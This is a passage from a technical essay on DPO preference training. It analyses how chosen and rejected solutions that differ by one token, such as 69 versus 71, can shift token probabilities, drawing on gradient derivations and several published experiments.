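An invented example with two-dimensional vectors shows how. The output vectors are (3, 1) for 69, (3, 0) for 71 and (2, 3) for a third number, 79, and their probabilities are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The hidden state moves in the direction (0, 1), which is the vector for 69 minus the vector for 71. A unit step adds 1 to the logit of 69, 0 to that of 71 and 3 to that of 79. The average gain, weighted by probability, is 1.7, so the log-probability of 69 initially changes at a rate of −0.7, that of 71 at −1.7 and that of 79 at +1.3. The margin between 69 and 71 widens as intended, but probability moves from both to 79. When both terms are counted, 69 still becomes less likely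 unless the first term, 0.6 × (h · h), exceeds 0.7.

Razin and colleagues identify two conditions that lower the chosen token's probability: a large inner product between the two output vectors, and other likely tokens whose vectors point in the direction W₆₉ − W₇₁. Similarity alone is not enough, because the second term in the formula would be zero if the two output vectors were identical. The chosen token's probability can fall only if a third token's rises, since if 69 and 71 had all the probability between them, a wider margin would necessarily raise 69.

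So the two theorems don't contradict each other. Ordinary DPO also trains the hidden layers, so the guarantee for frozen hidden states doesn't apply to it. But the log-probability of the chosen response doesn't have to fall. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to prefer "Positive" to "Negative" or the reverse, depending on the sentiment of a statement. The log-probability of the chosen label rose in this one-token version of the task, and nothing in their description suggests that they froze the hidden layers.

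### What happened to "Yes" and "No"

In their one-token experiments, Razin and colleagues asked the model in each prompt whether it would say a given statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with DPO for 100 steps per run, with β at 0.1. They did ten runs in each setting and kept only those in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

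| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable gains from start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | "Yes" after a space +0.60, "Yes" +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space +0.44, "no" after a space +0.40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | "Yes" +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "No" +0.84 |
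| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" after a space +0.69, "yes" +0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" +0.86 |

Each reported fall is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged across runs, not the change from start to end. In four of the six settings, the chosen token's probability ended well above where it started. The exceptions are OLMo-1B with "No" over "Never" and Llama-3-8B with "Yes" over "No".

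The most alarming shift, from "No" to "Yes" in OLMo-1B, was also temporary. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three tokens that gained the most in all eight stable runs. By step 25, the token with the largest gain, 0.90, was "no" preceded by a space, which is the right answer in a different spelling. A developer who stopped training early would therefore have had a model that gave the opposite answer.

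In the first row, the probability of "Yes" rose and then fell, which fits a push that does not fade. It was 0.87 above its starting value after 5 steps, 0.42 above after 25, and 0.18 above after 100. Supervised fine-tuning would have almost stopped pushing once "Yes" was nearly certain. DPO with a β of 0.1 was still far from a margin of 22 nats when "Yes" peaked, unless "No" had already become extremely rare, so it probably kept moving the hidden state in a direction that favored another spelling.

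The second theorem of Razin and colleagues explains which tokens gain probability. The log-probability of a token outside the pair rises with the inner product between its output vector and the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens. Output vectors often encode meaning, so subtracting "Never" from "No" can remove much of the negation that the two words share. They split this difference into a part along the chosen token's vector and a perpendicular part. The perpendicular part was longer in all six settings. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the part along the chosen token's vector.

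None of these experiments used numbers, so extending their results to 69 and 71 is an inference. The two numbers occur in similar contexts and may well have similar output vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other would then remove much of what marks both as two-digit numbers and leave what distinguishes them. The tokens that gain could include 79, 68, or 69 with a leading space. All but the last would be errors, and an arithmetic answer has fewer harmless substitutes than a yes-or-no answer, which can be spelled several ways. However, a model that does subtraction problems reliably already gives other numbers very little probability, so any of them would need many updates to overtake 69.

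Other training pairs also affect the scores in this problem, because the same numbers recur across the dataset. If another problem has 69 as its wrong answer, DPO lowers the output score of 69 there. Razin and colleagues show that this also lowers 69 in the first problem when the hidden states of the two prompts have a positive inner product, which was true of every pair of prompts they checked in this dataset. A training pair that doesn't involve 69 can have the same effect by raising a token that competes with it.

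### Concentration or dilution

Fodeh and colleagues describe almost the opposite effect when DPO is trained on near-identical outputs, which they call gradient dilution. In their account, the update spreads over brackets, field names and other formatting, and too little of it reaches the few tokens that decide whether a record is correct. They sorted the tokens of JSON records into three groups (critical tokens, brackets and punctuation, and other formatting) and tracked how much of the gradient each group received. Under plain DPO and several of its variants, a visible share went to the two formatting groups.

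The shared prefix can't dilute the update, since its gradient cancels. Any dilution must come from the tail, and the amount depends on the tail's length and the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. DPO gives every token the same weight, but the gradients differ in size. For a token that already has a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to the logits has a norm of at most 0.014. At the point of divergence, the norm is √2, about 1.41.

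The running example has six tail tokens in each solution. If all twelve had a probability of 0.99, their gradients would add up to at most 0.17, about an eighth of the gradient at the point of divergence. If each solution had 100 such tail tokens, the total could reach 2.8, twice the gradient at the point of divergence. So a long tail can dilute the update even if every token in it is easy to predict.

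These totals overstate the dilution because they ignore cancellation between the two tails. Yuan and colleagues compared token-level gradients for their pair of sentiment answers, which differ only in "positive" and "negative". The gradients for those two words pointed in opposing directions, while those for identical words were much more alike, with a cosine similarity close to 1 for some. DPO subtracts the rejected solution's gradients from the chosen solution's, so similar gradients of similar size largely cancel and opposing ones reinforce each other.

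Dilution better describes some of the pairs that Fodeh and colleagues built. One of their four kinds of rejected output changes a single label, much as 71 replaces 69, but another deletes a record and a third inserts a false one. Deleting a record also removes its brackets, field names and values, so these tokens appear only in the chosen output and have no counterpart in the rejected output to cancel them.

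The other measurements in the TAB-PO paper fit the view that the update concentrates on a few tokens at least as well. TAB-PO adds a term that supports correct tokens the model is unsure of, and this term acted mostly on the critical tokens. The model was therefore already fairly sure of the formatting tokens, and gradients are small on tokens the model is sure of. The preference part of TAB-PO is the ordinary DPO loss, so the added term may be what puts a larger share of the gradient on critical tokens, while DPO's own gradient is distributed as before.

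Test scores also don't show whether the signal is diluted or concentrated. On PV-Miner, a set of clinical messages, plain DPO changed the F1 score for top-level labels by between −5.1 and +3.4 points across six models, compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds. Either a diluted signal or a concentrated one that damages the tokens around it could produce such mixed results.

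Concentration describes the update more accurately than dilution when the two solutions differ by one number near the end. Dilution fits pairs of solutions or steps that the model wrote independently, because every place where the model was unsure of its phrasing contributes a sizeable gradient, whether or not the phrasing matters. The update can also concentrate on the wrong token. The two solutions to the maximization problem first differ at "Step" and "First", so the +1 and −1 would fall on those words, several tokens before either solution reaches the algebra.

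## After the divergence: the DPO-Positive argument

After the correct solution reaches 69 and the incorrect one reaches 71, both continue with ". The answer is". DPO pushes the probability of these tokens up in the correct solution and down in the incorrect one. The two pushes cancel in the shared prefix, but they need not cancel here, because the model conditions on different preceding text in each solution. Pal and colleagues argued that the harm from training on close pairs arises in this part of the solution, and they proposed DPO-Positive to prevent it.

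In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) report the claim as a loss of accuracy, but the gradient argument supports only a fall in log-probability. As Yuan and colleagues restate the argument, the two solutions differ in one token in the middle, and the model assigns each later shared token a higher probability after the correct text than after the incorrect text.

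### How one shared token loses probability

Suppose the next token in both solutions is "The". Let P(v) be the model's probability for token v at this position after the correct text, and Q(v) its probability after the incorrect text. As with 69 and 71, the gradient with respect to each token's logit is 1 if the solution has that token at this position and 0 otherwise, minus the model's probability for that token.

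DPO subtracts the gradient for the incorrect solution from the one for the correct solution. At the point of divergence, the probabilities dropped out of this subtraction and left +1 on 69 and −1 on 71. Here both solutions contain the same token, so the ones drop out and the probabilities stay:

push on the logit of v = Q(v) − P(v)

If the model is surer of "The" after the correct text, the push on "The" is negative. An invented example with three possible tokens shows the sizes:

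| Token | Probability after the correct text | Probability after the incorrect text | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| So | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 0.20 | +0.15 |

Yuan and colleagues apply this one push to the logits in both contexts. To first order, the log-probability of "The" in the correct solution then changes by

[1 − P(The)] × [Q(The) − P(The)] − sum over the other tokens of P(v) × [Q(v) − P(v)]

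which is 0.1 × (−0.3) − 0.05 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.15, or −0.045. The unit is the step size multiplied by the weight in front of the DPO gradient.

The loss still improves. The push lowers the log-probability of "The" after the incorrect text by 0.18, four times as much as after the correct text, because the model had given it a lower probability there. The margin therefore widens by 0.135. DPO has separated the two solutions in a way unrelated to subtraction, by lowering the probability of a token they share and lowering it more in the incorrect one.

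### The change in each zone

Theorem 3 of Yuan and colleagues adopts the assumptions of Pal and colleagues and gives the change for every token of the correct solution. Every position has its own logits in this setting, so nothing carries over from one position to another. For a pair in which the model gives 69 a probability of 0.5 and 71 a probability of 0.4, the three zones look like this:

| Zone | Change in the log-probability of each token in the correct solution | In the example |
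|---|---|---|
| Shared prefix | 0 | 0 |
| Point of divergence | 1 − P(69) + P(71) | +0.9 |
| Shared tokens in the tail | the expression above | −0.045 each |

At the divergence, the correct formula gives 1 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Equation 13 in the paper's main text swaps the two probabilities and would give 1.1.

The slip doesn't affect the direction, since neither version of the formula can be negative when both probabilities lie between 0 and 1. But under the correct formula, the gain shrinks as the model assigns a higher probability to 69, whereas under the printed one it would grow.

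### How long a tail outweighs the gain

If the correct solution gains 0.9 in log-probability at the divergence and loses 0.045 at each shared token after it, the changes cancel out after 20 shared tokens. With 21, its total log-probability falls by 0.045. The incorrect solution loses 1.1 at the divergence and 0.18 at each of the 21 later tokens, or 4.88 in total. The margin grows by about 4.8, and more than half of that growth comes from tokens that are the same in both solutions.

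The figure of 20 depends heavily on the invented probabilities. Keeping the gain at 0.9 and splitting the leftover probability evenly between two other tokens gives a wide range:

| Probability of the shared token after the correct text | After the incorrect text | Change per token in the correct solution | Tokens that cancel a gain of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.09 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.045 | 20 |
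| 0.99 | 0.50 | −0.007 | about 120 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.0003 | 3,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.18 | the token gains |

Even if the model is much less confident of a token after the incorrect text, the gap matters little when the model is nearly certain of that token after the correct text. The general reason, given by Dutulescu and colleagues, is that the absolute values of a token's gradient with respect to the logits add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. At a probability of 0.99 this sum is 0.02, so almost any update leaves the probability nearly unchanged. The most affected tokens are those that the model is somewhat unsure of in the correct solution and considerably less sure of in the incorrect one.

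The gain at the divergence varies too. If the model already gives 69 a probability of 0.95 and 71 only 0.02, the gain is 0.07, and two tail tokens that lose 0.045 each outweigh it. This could easily happen when a developer plants an error that the model would rarely make. But a model that good at subtraction is probably also good at predicting the rest of the solution. If its tail tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, it still takes more than 200 of them to cancel the 0.07 gain.

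The formulas describe a single small step, and the balance can get worse over many steps. The gain at the divergence fades as the probability of 69 approaches 1, while the losses in the tail can grow. Suppose repeated pushes have lowered the logit of "The" by 1 relative to its two competitors. Its probability after the correct text is then 0.77 instead of 0.90, and the next step of the same size lowers its log-probability by 0.14 instead of 0.045. The widening margin slows this down by reducing the weight on the gradient, but with a β of 0.1 this happens late. A pair that starts below the break-even length could therefore end up above it during training.

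### Whether the two contexts move together

The negative sign in the tail depends on applying the same update to both contexts. Yuan and colleagues define separate probability distributions for the correct and incorrect solutions after the divergence, and note that these are not independent because the same model produces both. In the proof, they subtract one gradient from the other and apply the difference to both distributions.

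If the two contexts had separate logits, the outcome would be the opposite. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the DPO gradient for this case. In the context of the preferred answer, the push is +[1 − P(v)] on the answer's own token and −P(v) on every other token. In the context of the rejected answer, the signs are reversed. "The" would then gain 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.015, in the correct solution, and every other token in the tail would gain too. There would be no break-even length, because a longer tail would only make the correct solution more probable.

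Both derivations are correct, but a language model's parameters are not its logits. Changing the parameters to lower "The" after the incorrect text also changes its logit after the correct text, to an extent that depends on how similarly the model processes the two texts. Suppose a fraction κ of the push from one context reaches the other. In the example, the change for "The" in the correct solution becomes

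0.015 − 0.06 × κ

With κ at 0 this is the result for separate logits, and with κ at 1 it is the −0.045 of theorem 3. The sign changes at 0.25. When the leftover probability divides among the other tokens in the same proportions in both contexts, there is a simple rule for this threshold. A shared token loses probability if

κ > [1 − P(token)] / [1 − Q(token)]

So the argument doesn't need the token's probabilities in the two contexts to move together perfectly. If the model is four times as uncertain after the incorrect text, κ only has to exceed 1/4 for the token to lose probability. But if the model is equally certain in both contexts, κ would have to exceed 1, and with any smaller value the token gains a little probability.

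The size of κ in a real model is harder to determine. If training changes only the output layer and the hidden states in the two contexts have the same length, κ is their cosine similarity (their inner product divided by the product of their lengths). Two texts that differ in one number a few tokens back probably produce similar hidden states. Yuan and colleagues found closely aligned gradients for identical words in their two sentiment answers, which is consistent with strong coupling, but those answers were only a few words long. The coupling could be weaker after a hundred tokens of text that builds on different numbers.

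### Whether the model is less sure after an arithmetic slip

The other assumption, about confidence, hardly matters in the running example. The tail is ". The answer is" followed by the number and a full stop. A model that has learned this template will predict the words almost perfectly after either number. If each of the five shared tokens has a probability of 0.99 after the correct text and 0.97 after the incorrect text, together they lose 0.0015, which is negligible next to the gain at the divergence.

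The sixth token is the repeated result, 69 in one solution and 71 in the other. Theorem 3 doesn't cover this token because it requires the text after the error to be identical, but the same method applies. If the model copies its earlier result with a probability of 0.98 in each case and gives the other number a probability of 0.01, the correct solution gains 0.0009 at this token. By this argument, DPO should make the correct solution in the running example more probable.

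Another kind of edit satisfies the theorem's conditions exactly and makes the argument much stronger. Suppose a developer changes only the first 69 to 71, so the incorrect solution reads "84 − 15 = 71. The answer is 69." The final 69 is now a shared token. After the correct text, the model might give 69 a probability of 0.98 and 71 a probability of 0.01. After the incorrect text, it might give 69 a probability of 0.2 and 71 a probability of 0.78, since 71 is the result in the working. The push on this position is −0.78 for 69 and +0.77 for 71.

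That push, applied to both contexts, lowers the final 69 in the correct solution by only 0.023, because the model already assigned it a very high probability. But the incorrect solution loses 1.22 at this token, more than the 1.1 it loses at the error. A large part of the training signal thus goes into making the model less likely to write 69 after "The answer is" and more likely to write 71. A coupling of 2.5% is enough to make the correct answer lose rather than gain. On this account, an error that the rest of the solution ignores is riskier than one that carries through to the end, even though the ignored error gives an edit distance of 1 instead of 2.

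Later text can also depend on the number less directly. If both solutions continue with a statement that the result divides evenly into three groups, that statement makes sense after 69 but not after 71. Models that check their own work may also fit the assumption. After a wrong result, such a model may give some probability to "Wait", which lowers the probability of continuing. If the contexts share the update, DPO then raises the probability of "Wait" after the correct result too, so the model would become slightly more likely to recheck correct arithmetic. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these papers tested it.

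The ordering can also be reversed. If a developer samples the incorrect solution from the model and takes the correct one from a different source, the model may assign higher probability to its own text. The shared tokens could then be more predictable after the incorrect text than after the correct text, as in the last row of the table, and DPO would make them more probable in both solutions.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared token is more probable after the correct text than after the incorrect text, and also that every other token in the vocabulary is less probable there, or equally so. Real distributions will often violate the second condition. Suppose the model gives the full stop 0.90 after 69, with the other 0.10 on a comma, and 0.85 after 71, with the other 0.15 on "Wait". The full stop is more probable after the correct text, yet it gains 0.005 there, because the push on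 its logit is −0.05 while the push on the comma, its only competitor in that context, is −0.10.

Structured output has the longest runs of tokens after the divergence. Fodeh and colleagues found that only about 20% of the tokens in their clinical records and 13% of those in their scientific ones bear directly on whether the record is correct. The longest clinical record had 1,140 tokens, and the longest scientific one had 3,112. If the error comes early in a record of that size, a loss of 0.0003 per token could cancel the gain, provided nearly all the small losses have the same sign.

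Their own argument for "preferred-token erosion" is weaker than theorem 3 but needs fewer assumptions. The margin is a sum over tokens, so it can grow even when one of the preferred tokens becomes less probable. This shows that DPO permits such erosion, but not which tokens will become less probable or that any will.

### The condition on whole solutions

Yuan and colleagues also derive a condition that does not depend on where the solutions differ or on separate logits for each position. It uses three numbers: W, the squared length of the chosen solution's gradient; R, the squared length of the rejected solution's gradient; and G, the gradient inner product between the two. After one small DPO step,

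change in the chosen solution's log-probability ∝ W − G

change in the rejected solution's log-probability ∝ G − R

This leaves three possible outcomes, apart from ties:

| Outcome | Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | more probable | less probable | G is smaller than both W and R |
| Both fall | less probable | less probable | G lies between W and R, and R is larger |
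| Both rise | more probable | more probable | G lies between R and W, and W is larger |

A small DPO step never narrows the margin between the chosen and rejected solutions, so the chosen solution's probability can't fall while the rejected one's rises. The change in each solution's probability also depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call "gradient entanglement".

Theorem 3 is a special case. The correct solution gains probability when W is greater than G, and the incorrect solution loses probability when R is greater than G. In the worked example, W is 0.42, G is −0.48 and R is 0.62 at the point of divergence, so the correct solution gains probability and the incorrect one loses it, as intended. At each shared tail token, W is 0.015, G is 0.06 and R is 0.24, so both solutions lose probability. Each position has its own logits, so W, G and R can each be summed over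 the positions after the prefix. Total G exceeds total W when the tail is longer than 20 tokens, and the correct solution then loses probability overall.

The correct solution can lose probability even when the two solutions' gradients are not very similar. In these sums, with 21 tail tokens and the prefix again left out, the cosine similarity is only about 0.38, but the gradient of the incorrect solution is 2.8 times as long. If the two gradients had the same length, G could not exceed W or R, and the correct solution would not become less probable however similar the gradients were. A small edit distance may well increase G, but the correct solution loses probability only if the incorrect solution's gradient is also longer. For a shared token in the tail, this means the model must be less sure of the token after the incorrect text, so the argument still depends on the assumption about confidence.

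Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected answer's gradient was often larger than the chosen answer's. In *InfoPO*, Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025) make this imbalance the main explanation for the fall in the chosen answer's probability. They write the gradient of the rejected answer's log-probability as the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself. They argue that this ratio becomes extremely large as the probability approaches zero, and that because the two answers share tokens, lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's.

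Dividing by the probability exaggerates the effect, because the gradient of a probability shrinks along with the probability. The ratio of the two therefore stays bounded when training works through logits. Under Dutulescu and colleagues' formula, the absolute values of the gradient for 71 add up to 1.2 when its probability is 0.4, and they never exceed 2, even if that probability falls to one in a billion. *Rethinking DPO* makes a similar argument about unbounded updates, but it differentiates the loss with respect to the probability of the rejected answer, which the optimizer does not adjust directly.

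A weaker version of the explanation holds for the tail. If training lowers a shared token's probability after the incorrect text from 0.99 to 0.5, the same total rises fiftyfold, from 0.02 to 1. The imbalance between the two gradients can therefore develop during training, even if the model began equally confident in both contexts. In Pal and colleagues' argument, the difference in confidence is there from the start. Measuring the model's confidence in the tail before and during training would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

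Entanglement also occurs in pairs that are not nearly identical. *ChainPrune* reports that, of the three outcomes, the intended one occurred 3.4% of the time for DPO, and the two unintended ones together occurred 85.6% of the time for SimPO. The pairs in that paper contrast longer with shorter reasoning, so a high rate of joint rises and falls is not by itself evidence of a small edit distance.

### The sentiment experiment

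To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues built four sets of preference pairs from a collection of tweets with sentiment labels. They kept only positive and negative statements, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". In each pair, the chosen answer gave the true label and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, then applied DPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶.

| Version | Answer with the positive label | Finding |
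|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive. | The chosen answer became more probable |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment. | The chosen answer became less probable |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | The chosen answer lost more than with the short suffix |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Gradients opposed each other at the label and agreed at the identical words |

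The results fall in the order theorem 3 predicts. This order is hard to explain by the number of edits, because one substitution turns the chosen answer into the rejected one in all four versions. The first three versions differ in how much identical text follows the label. Dividing the edit distance by length would rank these three correctly, but only because all the added text comes after the difference.

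The cosine similarity between the gradients of the whole answers followed the same pattern. In the single-token version, it soon fell below zero and stayed there. In the suffix versions, it was positive, and higher with the longer suffix.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their condition was not violated in either suffix version, though these were the two versions meant to show the harm. G never became large enough for the formula to predict a fall, so the chosen answers should have gained probability, but they lost it. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose.

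Interactions between training pairs are another possible reason. The formula covers only one pair, but in this dataset "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" is the chosen answer for some statements and the rejected answer for others. A training step on a negative statement lowers that answer's probability, and some of the decrease will carry over to positive statements. The same happens in arithmetic to numbers that are right in one problem and wrong in another, but seldom to whole sentences.

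The comparison between the short and long suffix is also less specific to theorem 3 than it looks, because a longer answer has more tokens whose log-probabilities can fall. It would lose more in total under any mechanism that lowers the log-probability of each shared token. The experiment varied the length of the suffix but not the model's relative confidence in it, which sets the sign in theorem 3. If the initial fine-tuning used the same fixed answers, GPT-2 may have been almost certain of "based on my judgement" after either label. The theorem would then predict almost no fall in the log-probabilities of those words at the start of training, so something else must have started the fall.

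## Does a small edit distance predict a falling probability?

If near-identical wording makes chosen answers lose probability, DPO should lower their probability more on pairs with a small edit distance than on other pairs in the same dataset. Razin and colleagues tested this on chat data, not worked solutions. Edit distance did not predict the fall in probability, but a measure computed from the model's hidden states did.

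### The percentile experiments

They took 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat answers, and 9,691 pairs from AlpacaFarm, which has human preferences. They ranked the pairs in each dataset by similarity and chose five subsets of 512 pairs: the least similar, the most similar, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained the model separately on each subset and recorded how much the log-probability of that subset's chosen answers changed, averaged over three runs.

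They did this with three measures of similarity. They included normalized edit distance because Pal and colleagues had proposed it. The other two were their own centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score and the inner product between the last hidden states of the two answers.

On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score matched their order by displacement exactly for every model. Five subsets would fall into the right order by chance once in 120 tries. The chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring subsets and lost a lot in the high-scoring ones. When the researchers ranked pairs by edit distance or by the last hidden states, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every subset, and the few falls were small. The pairs with the fewest edits did not show the large fall that the claim predicts.

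The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO in place of DPO, and with the learning rate multiplied by five or halved. The models were OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B.

Razin and colleagues accept that Pal and colleagues showed, in controlled settings, that pairs with a small edit distance can cause displacement, but they argue that edit distance doesn't indicate displacement in more general data. Both can be true, since a small edit distance may cause displacement in constructed pairs and still explain little of the variation across a chat dataset.

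### What the CHES score measures

Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all the positions of the chosen answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

The score is closely related to Yuan and colleagues' result that the chosen answer loses probability when the gradient inner product G exceeds W, the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient. For the output layer alone, G and W are both sums over pairs of positions. Each term is the inner product of the hidden states at the two positions, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how similar the model's prediction errors are there.

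These coefficients lie between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that, on average across their models and datasets, more than 69% of them were positive, so they set every coefficient to one, which turns G − W into the CHES score. A high score therefore means that, by this rough estimate, pushing against the rejected answer lowers the chosen answer's probability more than pushing for the chosen answer raises it.

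### The score of a close pair

Suppose two solutions share an opening. Let P be the sum of the hidden states that are the same in both, and A and B the sums of the remaining hidden states in the correct and incorrect solutions. Substituting P + A for S⁺ and P + B for S⁻ gives

CHES = (P + A) · (B − A)

In the running example, the shared prefix has 10 tokens, and P covers 11 positions. The extra position is the point of divergence, where the hidden state is also shared because the model predicts 69 or 71 from the same preceding text. A and B each cover the six tail positions.

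If the two solutions are identical, B equals A and the score is zero. The score is also zero if they differ only in their last token, because no tokens follow the difference. Every pair of one-token answers therefore scores zero, including the "Yes" and "No" pairs that showed large falls in probability. The score does not reflect those falls because it leaves out the tokens' output vectors.

For most other pairs, the score depends heavily on length. If S⁺ and S⁻ are equally long as vectors, the score can't be above zero, and it reaches zero only when they are the same vector. A positive score requires S⁻ to be longer than S⁺. This happens most easily when the rejected answer has more tokens, because hidden states in current models tend to point in broadly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different answers were positive.

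Assuming that every inner product between two hidden states is 1 gives a crude estimate of how large the effect can be. The score is then the chosen answer's length times how many more tokens the rejected answer has. The last two rows below use the lengths of real UltraFeedback pairs that Razin and colleagues give as examples of very high and very low scores. Edit distances are divided by the length of the longer answer.

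| Pair | Tokens in chosen answer | Tokens in rejected answer | Edit distance | Score in this simplified case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 17 | 17 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Incorrect solution rambles on for 100 more tokens | 17 | 117 | at least 0.85 | 1,700 |
| Correct solution is the long one | 117 | 17 | at least 0.85 | −11,700 |
| Word problem about birdhouses | 210 | 425 | at least 0.50 | 45,150 |
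| Recipe for crab bisque | 508 | 16 | at least 0.96 | −249,936 |

Swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes the CHES score but not the edit distance. The second and third rows have the same edit distance but opposite CHES scores. A measure that doesn't depend on which answer is longer can't distinguish pairs where the chosen answer's probability should rise from pairs where it should fall.

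The two measures also rank near-identical pairs differently. These pairs are the most similar in any dataset by edit distance, but those of equal length have a CHES score close to zero, which may be in the middle of the range if the dataset also contains very long and very short rejected answers.

An arithmetic problem about a birdhouse shows that two solutions can have a high CHES score even when the edit distance between them is large. The pair's score is among the ten highest for Llama-3-8B. The chosen answer works out the cost of the wood, adds the profit and reaches $32, while the rejected answer sets up a series of pointless proportions and is twice as long.

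### What the score leaves out

In a close pair, setting all the coefficients to one removes most of what the earlier analysis relied on. At the point of divergence, for example, W and G differ only because their coefficients differ, so setting both to one removes the gain for 69. Doing this may be harmless when two chat answers differ throughout.

CHES also doesn't capture the mechanism that Pal and colleagues proposed for the tail, in which shared tokens lose the most probability when the update carries over fully from one context to the other. In the output layer, this happens when the two contexts have the same hidden states. But A then equals B, so CHES is zero regardless of the tail's length or how much less sure the model is after the error.

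A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a close pair is safe. The full theorem of Razin and colleagues keeps the coefficients and allows for this mechanism, but the simplified score does not, so the score's success on chat data is not evidence against the argument about the tail.

P is also a problem because the score gives every shared token the same weight, whether the model predicts it with near certainty or with little confidence. The product P · (B − A) represents the effect that training on the tails has on the shared positions, and this effect can make a prefix drift. But if the incorrect tail is slightly longer, a long and perfectly predictable prefix can produce a high score even though its probability will hardly change.

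### How far the test applies to solutions

Chat datasets may contain few pairs like the running example, because two answers to an open-ended request rarely differ in a single number, especially if different models wrote them. The most similar subset of UltraFeedback covers about a tenth of the sampled pairs, so a few nearly identical pairs could have little effect on its average. Pairs made by editing a correct solution may all be closer than the typical pair in that subset. The experiment shows that edit distance is a poor predictor of a falling probability over the wide range found in chat data, but it doesn't show what happens between distances of 0.01 and 0.2.

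Training was also short. One pass over 512 pairs with a batch size of 32 takes 16 updates, and the learning rate was 10⁻⁷, one-fiftieth of the rate Yuan and colleagues used in their sentiment experiment. Losses in the tail can grow as training goes on, so 16 small updates might be too few to reveal them. But these updates were enough to produce severe displacement in the subsets with high CHES scores, so the test could detect a strong effect.

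It is also unclear how much of CHES's success comes from length alone. The researchers noticed that rejected answers were often longer in pairs with high scores and shorter in pairs with low scores. But they did not rank pairs by the difference in length, a comparison that would have been informative and taken little compute.

For their refusal experiments, they used a length-corrected version of the score. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores still lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers, by 45.7 for Gemma-2B-IT and 27.7 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With all the pairs, it fell by 59.2 and 48.1. Low scores no longer went with rising probabilities, as one would expect if length largely explained the earlier association. The comparison with the percentile experiments is weak, because 5% is only about 18 pairs and the learning rate was 50 times as high.

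Finally, the percentile experiments measured the probability of answers in the training pairs, not the quality of what the model wrote afterwards.

### Similarity in later work

Later papers often treat different kinds of similarity as one. *DPO-Shift* (2025), which also observed displacement on held-out pairs, names "semantic similarity" between the answers as an important cause and cites both Pal and colleagues and Razin and colleagues. But Pal and colleagues wrote about edits, while Razin and colleagues wrote about hidden states and found in their experiment that the two kinds of similarity do not agree.

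Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use a different criterion, calling a pair noisy if the reference model gives its two answers similar likelihoods. The running example, with its improbable 71, may not be noisy in this sense. They keep noisy pairs because these may still hold useful information. To learn from them, they try small random changes to the model, check whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update.

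*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) offers some support for that objection. It used CHES to filter UltraFeedback before training Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave alignment scores of 8.13 and 13.91, while keeping 50% gave 6.16 and 11.93. The pairs that CHES marks as risky may therefore be useful, although keeping 50% also left less training data overall.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has no learning signal when chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution. This condition depends on how often each answer appears as chosen or rejected across the dataset, not on how similar the two texts in a pair are, so the result doesn't imply that close pairs are useless. If every chosen solution ends in 69 and every rejected one in 71, the two distributions share no answers, even though each pair differs by only two tokens.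 The paper's theory also treats an answer that never appears in the data as unaffected by training, so it can't describe probability moving to a third answer.

Researchers who build preference data also disagree about how close the two responses in a pair should be. *Self-Explore* favors distant pairs, Xu and colleagues favor close ones, and *DCRM* favors close ones with large differences in reward.

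### Evidence from mathematics

There appears to be no controlled test of whether a small edit distance between correct and incorrect solutions predicts a falling probability for the correct ones. Such a test would keep the problems and correct solutions fixed and vary the edit distance of the incorrect solutions, while holding their length and the position of the error constant. It would track the probability of the correct solutions separately before, at and after the point where the two solutions diverge. *PORT* (2024) uses similar data, with incorrect steps made by corrupting digits, but it reports accuracy rather than probability.

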